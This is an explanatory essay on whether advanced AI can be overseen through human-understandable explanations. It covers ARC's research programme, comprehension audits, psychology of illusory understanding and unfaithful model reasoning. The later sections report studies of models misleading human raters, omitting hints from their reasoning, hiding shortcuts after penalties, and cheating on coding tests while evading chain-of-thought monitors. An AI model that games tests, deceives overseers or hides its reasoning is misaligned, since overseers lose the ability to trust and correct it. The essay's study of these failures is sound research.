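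This works because everyone agrees on what winning at chess means. Another reader objected that nothing inside a model determines what counts as serving people well. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on facts that are in neither the model nor the instruction. A complete account of the computation would include every difference between the two cases but wouldn't show which ones matter.

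Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, largely concedes the point. ARC's plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, and Winer considers this the most neglected part of the programme. To detect an attempt by an AI to seize control, Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. Making the estimate needs no reader, but what is being estimated depends on what human investigators could recognise, and Christiano admits that this method would miss a takeover they wouldn't notice.

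I think the objection shows that people still need to understand something, but not that they must understand the explanation itself. Mathematicians can trust a machine-checked proof without reading every line, because they understand the theorem and have reason to trust the checker. But they start with a precise theorem, and nobody has yet stated "this system will not harm us" that precisely.

### The dispute over ARC's plan

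The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob published a detailed critique of ARC's agenda, and Hilton called it probably the best critique he had read. Vaintrob thinks heuristic explanations are worth studying but objects to ARC basing a plan for making AI safe on them. He compares this with Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple grid-based programs. Such programs can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the right basis for a theory of everything.

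More specifically, Vaintrob objects that surprise accounting measures an explanation somebody already has. The circuit example shows how to score the pattern of gates, but a person had to spot the pattern first. He also doubts that assumptions about independence are the natural way to describe everything a network does. For example, ARC had not proposed which assumptions would capture the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in a network that generates images. He expects researchers to make more progress by studying particular phenomena and finding suitable concepts for each.

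Hilton did not claim to have fully answered this. He said he was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations in place of verbal stories. He was less sure about basing those explanations on independence assumptions, and thought ARC had spent too long on even more specific requirements. In his view, the story-based approach had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. He also argued that since an automatic process builds neural networks step by step, a similar process may be able to build explanations of them.

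Vaintrob replied that by the first of these standards Darwin would have deserved no credit until somebody used his theory to breed better crops. But he agreed with Hilton that an easy-to-understand story about the inner workings of advanced AI is unlikely. They disagree about how to find good explanations, but neither expects those explanations to be simple enough for a lay audience.

### How far the method reaches

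ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random parameters. Without running any inputs through the network, their method calculates the average value of each unit in a layer, how the units vary together, and some finer departures from a bell curve, then uses these figures to calculate those for the next layer. For a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network.

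In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent, whereas that many runs would usually not include a single such event. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

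Training makes the problem much harder, even in tiny networks. One network in ARC's *AlgZoo* has 10 parameters, picks the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of its accuracy has a total surprise of about 40 bits, and more than half of that comes from two pairs of quantities that training made almost exactly equal. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. By ARC's standards, a full explanation of a language model with billions of parameters is a very long way off.

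Hilton reports that, for small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the chance of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs. In 2026 ARC and the competition site AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimates. It again starts with random networks, because estimation is so hard for trained ones.

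Any reader may also be limited in what they could learn from a finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's parameters were scrambled this way, neither a person nor a computer could explain them by inspection. ARC therefore plans to build each explanation during training, while the model's structure is forming. Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Work on another planned use of explanations, detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold.

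Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation in ARC's sense, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

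## Whether an AI more capable than its overseers should be held to what they understand

Suppose ARC succeeds, and a computer can estimate from an explanation nobody can read how likely an AI's next action is to end in disaster. Someone still has to decide whether to let the AI act. A strict rule would settle many cases by forbidding any action the overseer can't understand. The House of Lords committee proposed something similar for decisions about individuals. But the rule is easier to defend for a loan, which a credit officer knows how to judge, than for a job the system does better than anyone who could check it.

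### Approval without understanding

The argument for the rule is that approval is supposed to stop bad plans. A manager who can't tell which plans are bad will approve them along with the rest, and her signature will only determine who gets the blame. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say that approving AI-written work without comprehending it "is meaningless". They are referring to a 2024 statement in which the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company could comply with that wording but defeat its purpose by having staff approve every change to its next model without reading any of them.

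Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the control of superhuman AI at OpenAI, predicted in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people overseeing vastly superhuman systems would be "like first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates". Developers train language models partly by having people rate their outputs. If a system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, raters couldn't tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so their ratings couldn't discourage backdoors.

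Overseers are more likely to succeed with systems only somewhat smarter than they are, because judging work is usually easier than doing it. Aschenbrenner says a paper that takes him months or years to write takes only a couple of hours to assess, though fraud may take longer to catch. He adds that this advantage is limited, since GPT-3 could not reliably detect misconduct by its successor, GPT-4.

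He expects that people will have to trust AI with work they can't follow, and wants researchers to find better grounds for that trust. For example, they could train a model to be honest on questions people can check, then study whether it stays honest on questions they can't. Someone who thinks AI should do only what its overseers understand can reply that until this research succeeds, the first grader has no grounds for trust and should refuse.

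### What the rule forbids

Refusing to act beyond what overseers understand is safe only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. A fungus is killing the colonies. In one version, the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, even though the ants can't grasp the reason. They may not develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond the ants' understanding, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans identify the fungus but do nothing about it, which can happen if they are forbidden to act on theories the ants can't understand.

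Letting the humans do as they choose also turns out badly. Conitzer imagines humans who get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, something the ants surely wanted. These humans cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the animals next to ant colonies to spear them there. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. If the ants understood, they would prefer to have no humans around, but nobody can explain to them what an anteater farm is.

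A rule against actions the ants cannot understand would have prevented both the farms and the antifungal, and the ants cannot tell which of the two they are giving up. How much they lose under the rule therefore depends on how trustworthy the humans already are. Conitzer also doubts that the rule would reliably stop the farmers. They could steer ants towards an anteater and kill the anteater at the last moment, and the ants would recognise each step without seeing the plan.

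Conitzer admits that the analogy breaks down in places, and he is discussing AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Human overseers can study, ask questions and run experiments. If an engineer could understand a proposal after a week's work, the rule delays the proposal by a week, which may matter little for a new power station but would be fatal for a patient in cardiac arrest. Conitzer also allows that people might accept missing some of what a superintelligent AI could do for them, as long as they acknowledge the loss.

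A capable system might also evade the rule by giving its overseers a simple but false explanation. Yampolskiy warns in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the mental capacity of particular people. How well this would work depends on what overseers have to do to show that they understand.

### Three tests of understanding

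A hypothetical example shows how much the meaning of "understand" matters. A city gets its electricity through three power lines. On a hot afternoon it draws 900 megawatts, 300 through each line. To prevent overheating, a safety switch disconnects any line that carries more than 400. If a storm brings down one line, the other two carry 450 each, both disconnect, and the city loses power.

The AI that manages the grid proposes to raise the limit to 480 megawatts and to disconnect a line only after it has carried more than 400 megawatts for 20 minutes. Engineers know that the lines can stand 450 megawatts for 30 minutes. Operators need 15 minutes to start a local power station, which would bring the load back below 400 megawatts.

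The easiest test is to have the overseer restate the proposal, for example by saying that the lines will be able to carry extra power for a limited time. This shows that she has read it, but she could restate a false explanation just as well.

A harder test is to have her predict the effects. If one line fails while the city is drawing 900 megawatts, the other two will carry 450 each and the lights will stay on. If the city is drawing 1,000, they will carry 500 each, which is over the new limit, so both will disconnect. Engineers can check her answers in a simulator. A false explanation can still pass if it leads to correct predictions for the questions that somebody thinks to ask.

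The hardest test is whether she can tell the proposal from a harmful variant. Suppose someone changes the 20 minutes to 200 and nothing else. If the local power station fails to start, the lines will overheat after half an hour and may be ruined, which could leave the city without power for weeks.

| Test | Original (20 minutes) | Harmful variant (200 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the change | Lines can carry extra power for a limited time | Same answer |
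| Predict what happens if one line fails at 900 megawatts | The lights stay on | Same answer |
| Decide whether to approve it | Approve | Reject, because the lines can stand the load for only 30 minutes |

To run this test fairly, the grid company could show her pairs of proposals, one sound and one altered, with the same explanation attached to both. Somebody who guesses will get one pair right half the time, but ten pairs in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. A soothing explanation that fits both versions won't help her choose. But somebody has to write the altered proposals, and people will write in the dangers they already know about. If only the AI can think of the subtle ones, its overseers must again rely on its honesty.

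A stricter test also forbids more. Suppose an AI running a city's power grid proposes to adjust 4,000 settings every few seconds to waste less power. The overseer can restate the aim, but she can't predict the effect of each adjustment or spot a bad batch in time. If the rule requires either, the city loses the power savings. She could instead approve fixed limits on what the lines may carry, enforced by switches that the AI can't alter, and let it act freely within them. This is a good compromise when people know which quantities to limit, but they can't set limits against dangers they don't know are possible.

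### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires much less than the strict rule. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, companies must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely, and they must remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

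Article 14 concerns the system in general, not each of its actions. A credit officer could know that a lending system is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and have the power to overrule it, without knowing why it refused a particular applicant. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk systems did not change what Article 14 requires.

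The Article also doesn't define how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether people understand something. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) criticises the Act for requiring a human's presence without specifying the conditions of that human's competence. This is a little unfair, since the Act does include the words "properly understand", but the Article gives a company no way to find out whether its overseers have that understanding.

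### Whether overseers stay competent

An overseer who passes a test today may fail it in two years if an AI has taken over the work that kept her in practice. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding a person needs to oversee an AI in a particular job. It consists of three abilities, none of which makes up for the lack of another: finding flaws in output that sounds right, rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure when something goes wrong, and noticing when to stop and call for help.

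Lin and colleagues want organisations to test these abilities without AI assistance, because an overseer matters most when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Software engineers would diagnose planted bugs, and doctors would review patient charts containing planted errors. Both are versions of the harmful-variant test. Lin and colleagues also warn against "explanation theater", where a system's explanations are designed to persuade people instead of helping them find mistakes.

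If people can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues say the organisation can redesign how people work with the AI, add a second reviewer, limit what the AI does alone, or give responsibility to a team that can cope. They do not say that the AI must stop, but the organisation must not hold someone responsible for decisions they had no means of judging.

They argue that better AI may make oversight more fragile, in reply to the objection that it will make human understanding unnecessary. They expect oversight to collapse suddenly when a rare failure occurs, because people get less practice at catching mistakes as a system makes fewer of them, and nobody notices the lost skill until then. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of where the threshold for collapse lies in any job.

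There is better evidence that relying on AI can stop people from acquiring the skills in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer needs most. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not significant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the gap in scores was even larger, but the assistant did save a significant amount of time.

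How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write or fix the code averaged below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 per cent or more. But participants chose how to use it, so keener learners may have asked more questions, and each pattern covered only two to seven people. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which require less thought from their users. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of note-taking, also found that students understood least with the most automated help, although they rated it the easiest to use.

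These experiments measured beginners for about an hour. They suggest that the next generation of grid engineers may never learn enough about how power lines work to notice a timer set to 200 minutes, but they do not show that experienced engineers forget what they already know.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything that experts couldn't understand. AI companies already face this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

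A study of public code from 224 organisations involved in AI found that regular contributors submitted a median of about 6,300 lines each per quarter in early 2024 and about 17,700 by spring 2026. The share of changes with no detectable AI involvement that another person reviewed stayed at around 80 per cent. But reviewers' comments fell from about 4 per thousand lines in early 2024 to about 1.8 by June 2026 on changes without detectable AI involvement and 1.4 on changes with it.

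These figures support the claim that reviewers' attention is spread more thinly. They don't show that reviewers understand less, since a long, routine change may need few comments, and the line counts include automatically generated files. The data also can't show whether difficulty will become a problem later than volume. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that overseers struggle to keep up. A person using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's steps and foreseeing their consequences.

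Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, the most detailed plan so far for making work conditional on people understanding it. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them at short notice to a meeting that resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last ninety minutes. The team can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. For each important question, at least one member must know the answer, and must have known it when the team approved the work.

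| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

If the team fails, it must pause development and the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands. A team with smaller gaps gets a conditional pass and a deadline. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has already released. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

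In one of the paper's fictional examples, AI agents have written about 70 per cent of a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, but wrongly says that the program leaves training runs that stop early out of the ranking. It fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. The team fails the audit because it can restate what the program does but can't predict its behaviour. In another example, an engineer has not found the cause of an odd result and gives a poor reason for ignoring it. He passes because he knows what he did and what he left unresolved. The audit tests for ignorance and leaves bad judgement to other checks. Lin and colleagues suggest planting faults, which would add the harmful-variant test.

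Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5 per cent, it takes 90. Audits could therefore reveal that a company is losing track of its own work, but they would miss a dangerous change that no auditor happened to pick.

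The audits also don't require anyone to explain the model's internals. Staff need only match the industry's general understanding of them, which is limited. A team could pass by explaining exactly how it trained a model, even if it had no idea why the model sometimes deceives people. The strict rule therefore covers how developers build AI but not how the finished AI behaves.

### Objections to the audits

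Bodkin and colleagues exempt internals to answer the objection that nobody fully understands these models. They argue that staff won't have time to cram before the meeting and that follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers. To avoid scapegoating individuals, they make the whole team responsible for understanding and bar managers from punishing anyone for a poor result.

The auditors' independence is harder to control. An auditor who relies on an AI company for income or access has a reason to be lenient, and competition gives the company a reason to want a lenient auditor. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer legally required audits by auditors the company does not choose. Few organisations currently have the expertise to carry them out. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand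 their work.

A more basic objection is that other AI systems could review the work better than tired people can. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has proved AI review adequate, and that human understanding should remain a requirement until someone makes a strong case for dropping it. Researchers are testing methods, such as debate, for weaker judges to check stronger systems, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading company that uses them in production. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on AI review, but nobody has proved human review adequate either, and their own figures suggest that it is becoming less thorough. A fairer approach would be to give both kinds of reviewer work with the same planted faults and count how many each finds.

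The audits also can't do much about work that is too hard to understand. A team that fails because it approved too much too quickly can slow down and study, but if no amount of study would be enough, the pause becomes permanent, and the company is in the same position as the humans who could not use the antifungal.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. Including a few people who had deliberately not read the work they were defending would help distinguish the two.

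## Whether explanations that people find clear tend to be true

The grid company could test its overseer by showing her a sound proposal next to an altered one, but in her daily work she sees only one explanation and acts on whether she finds it clear. Requiring explanations to be comprehensible would also screen out most false ones if clear explanations were usually true. If clarity were unrelated to truth, the requirement would only protect her from confusion.

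Few experiments measure clarity and truth together. Psychologists more often ask people how satisfying they find an explanation, or how well they think they understand something, and compare the answers with facts the experimenters already know. Satisfaction matters here, though it differs from clarity, because satisfied people tend to stop looking for a better explanation.

### One cause or two

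In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent preferred the single disease.

This is good reasoning if the diseases are equally common. If each affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, independently of the others, an alien has a 1 in 15 chance of having the first disease and a 1 in 225 chance of having both of the others. So Lombrozo changed the numbers. In one version the first disease still affected 50 aliens, but the other two affected 610 and 620. The chance of having both is then (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for the single disease. Two diseases are now the better diagnosis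 by ten to one, yet 39 per cent of students still chose one. Another group watched healthy and sick aliens appear on a screen instead of reading figures, with similar results:

| Probability of the single disease, compared with both of the others | Chose the single disease (figures on paper) | Chose the single disease (aliens on screen) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Nine-tenths as likely | 89% | 59% |
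| Half as likely | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as likely | 39% | 41% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 or 27 people, but the trend is clear. The students took account of the frequencies but started with a bias towards a single cause. Lombrozo estimates that the first group behaved as if a single cause were about four times as probable as the alternative before they considered the frequencies. When the frequencies made it half as likely as the alternative, the combined odds were 4 × ½, or two to one in its favour, and two-thirds of the students chose it.

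The preference also affected what people remembered. Among those who watched the screen when the single disease was half as likely as the pair, people who had chosen the single disease estimated afterwards that 19 per cent of the aliens had it. Those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8 per cent, and the true figure was just under 7. People who accepted the simpler explanation seem to have adjusted their memory of the evidence to fit it.

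Lombrozo removed most of the bias by also telling students how many aliens had both of the other diseases. In one version of the experiment, this reduced the share who chose the single disease from 61 to 17 per cent. Most students could do the multiplication, since they got a similar calculation right on the next page. They apparently didn't think to do it when one explanation already felt good enough.

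Young children have the same bias. Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle* (2012), showed children aged about four to six a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter then pretended to knock over a bag of chips by accident, and the light and fan came on. When the bag's contents made the two explanations equally likely, 8 of 16 children said a blue chip had fallen in, and only one said a red and a green. When the bag held 18 red chips, 18 green and one blue, red and green together were six times as likely as blue. Ten of 16 children then said red and green, but 5 still said blue. Adults given the same task relied only on the probabilities, perhaps because numbers of red and green chips are easier to compare than two fractions.

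People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest in cases like Treda's, which have two separate effects to explain. It was weaker when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites experiments in which people preferred explanations that were longer, had more causes, or gave the phenomenon a name that added nothing. There are therefore several ways to write an explanation that satisfies readers without informing them.

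### Feeling that one understands

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. The standard demonstration is a 2002 experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again.

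People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. The drop in ratings was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, according to a later calculation from two of their studies. Other researchers have found the illusion in children and experts, and for government policies as well as household devices. Graduates overestimated their grasp of subjects they had studied, but not of everyday things like wifi.

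The cause of the illusion is still disputed. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found it was larger for topics that people think they ought to understand. But in their 2024 experiment, which asked 255 students about events in their country's history, neither thinking they ought to understand a topic nor doing a distracting memory task made a direct difference. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know. It also predicts, reasonably, that the illusion will grow as AI supplies answers more readily.

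None of this shows that a false explanation feels as good as a true one, because the participants were rating their own knowledge. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested that directly. They made two videos about force, equally long and designed to be equally easy to follow. One was correct. The other taught two common mistakes: that a moving object stores force until it runs out, and that an object needs a constant force to keep moving. Both mistakes fit everyday experience, since a bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling. (Friction slows it.)

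Kulgemeyer and Wittwer randomly assigned 149 physics learners, most of whom knew little about the subject, to watch either a true or a false explanation on video. Afterwards they asked the learners whether the explanation was correct and easy to understand, whether they had understood the concept, and whether they needed more teaching. The two groups believed equally strongly that they had understood, although Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected this belief to be stronger after the false video. Those who saw the false video had more misconceptions and less correct knowledge, so these learners' feeling of having understood did not indicate which video was true.

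The learners were beginners, and the researchers had made the false video as clear as the true one. Outside the laboratory, people who know their subject may explain it more clearly on average, so clarity may be some evidence of truth. But explanations from an AI system that can write fluently about anything are much more like the two videos, since the false ones can be as clear as the true ones.

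### Neuroscience that explains nothing

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether people can tell an explanation from a restatement. Participants read about 18 findings from psychology, including the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely repeats the finding. Some versions also included a claim that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explains nothing further.

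Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations as less satisfying with it than without it.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors. Adding neuroscience to an explanation again raised its ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Good explanations got higher ratings than bad ones at every level of expertise, but the gap was small. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Even some experienced academics gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

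The same researchers had used the curse-of-knowledge example in a lecture course since 2008. Over the years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. So adding neuroscience doesn't always raise ratings, at least with science students and this example. Results varied a lot from year to year, and a stable pattern appeared only after about 400 students.

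Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among lay people. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that adding brain pictures to the neuroscience text made no further difference to students' ratings, and *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2015) found little evidence that such images are unduly persuasive. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged longer explanations more satisfying, but other experiments show that length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience.

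These results give the comprehensibility test some support. Readers prefer real explanations to empty ones, and training seems to make them harder to impress. But the bad explanations in these experiments were circular, which a careful reader can detect from the text alone. If a bank's letter gives the wrong reason for a refusal, the reader would need information from outside the letter to find out.

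### False conclusions from true explanations

A clear explanation can mislead people even when it is perfectly faithful. For *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study's two models used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. Both were simple enough to explain exactly. Each participant saw four types of explanation.

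For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only the first could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how much each measurement mattered to the model overall. The first statement was that glucose mattered most, which anyone could check against the chart. The second was that raising a person's insulin and body mass index would raise the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer, because the chart didn't show whether raising a measurement would raise or lower the risk.

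| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on what it stated |
|---|---|---|
| Map of decisions | How the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | How much each measurement matters overall | 68% |
| Smallest change | What would have to differ to reverse this prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | Its equation or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanation left open. They did best with the smallest-change explanations, where 39 per cent correctly answered that they couldn't tell. Guessing among the three possible answers would have got 33 per cent. People who understood more of what an explanation stated were no better at recognising what it left out. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly answered that they couldn't tell.

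Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the most comprehensible explanations are the most misleading. People over-interpreted the map and the bar chart significantly more than the smallest-change explanations, but not significantly more than the model itself, which was the hardest of the four to understand. The safer conclusion is that readers over-interpret nearly everything, and that clarity doesn't prevent this. A bank could reduce the problem by stating in its letter what the letter does not show, such as whether paying off the debt would be enough.

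### Models that explain themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the truth and wrote the explanations accordingly. When a language model explains its own behaviour, researchers have to find out what the model did before they can judge whether its explanation is true.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal pathways estimated the approximate size of the answer. Another worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

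A child could follow that explanation and use it to do other sums. It also predicts the model's answers when they are correct. But it describes arithmetic as people write about it, which the model learned from text, rather than the method the model developed in training.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

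The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Since people tend to find longer explanations more satisfying, readers might well have preferred the unfaithful ones. Both models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

Training a model to get more answers right at first raised the share of hints it mentioned, but the share levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Some wrote detailed arguments that the wrong answer was right.

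Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the problem does not appear to have gone away. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its behaviour than its predecessors' reasoning did about theirs.

### Training that rewards a good impression

Clarity can be a useful sign that an explanation is true when nobody is optimising for clarity. Once a developer rewards a model for explanations that people approve of, the model gets as much reward for a false explanation that seems right as for a true one.

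Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training a model on people's ratings can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They had people judge models' answers from before and after this training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, which was either to a question about a long text or to a programming problem. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

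The model had learned to defend its mistakes more convincingly. On the reading questions, it selected evidence that favoured its answer or invented it, and kept its argument consistent. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests a hurried person would run. The researchers had not asked for this behaviour. They used the ordinary method of rewarding the model for approval, and the judges were short of time, as reviewers often are.

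A penalty on explanations that look bad can do similar damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who judged the model by reading its reasoning would have thought most of the problem had been solved.

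Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, developers have to leave some ugly reasoning alone so that they can see it. Similarly, if a company trains its model to pass the comprehensibility test, by rewarding explanations that readers find clear and acceptable, the test becomes less able to detect false explanations. The test is more informative for explanations that the company hasn't trained the model to improve.

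### When a model has to reason in the open

Chains of thought still reveal a lot of misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used an older, weaker model to look for cheating by a more capable one that was learning to write code. For example, the capable model sometimes made a program stop before its tests could run, so that the program would appear to have passed. The weaker model caught 95 per cent of this kind of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and outputs. The capable model had often written down its plan in the chain of thought.

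The same team then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, much as Gemini did by accident. So the high detection rate held for reasoning that nobody had trained to hide such intentions.

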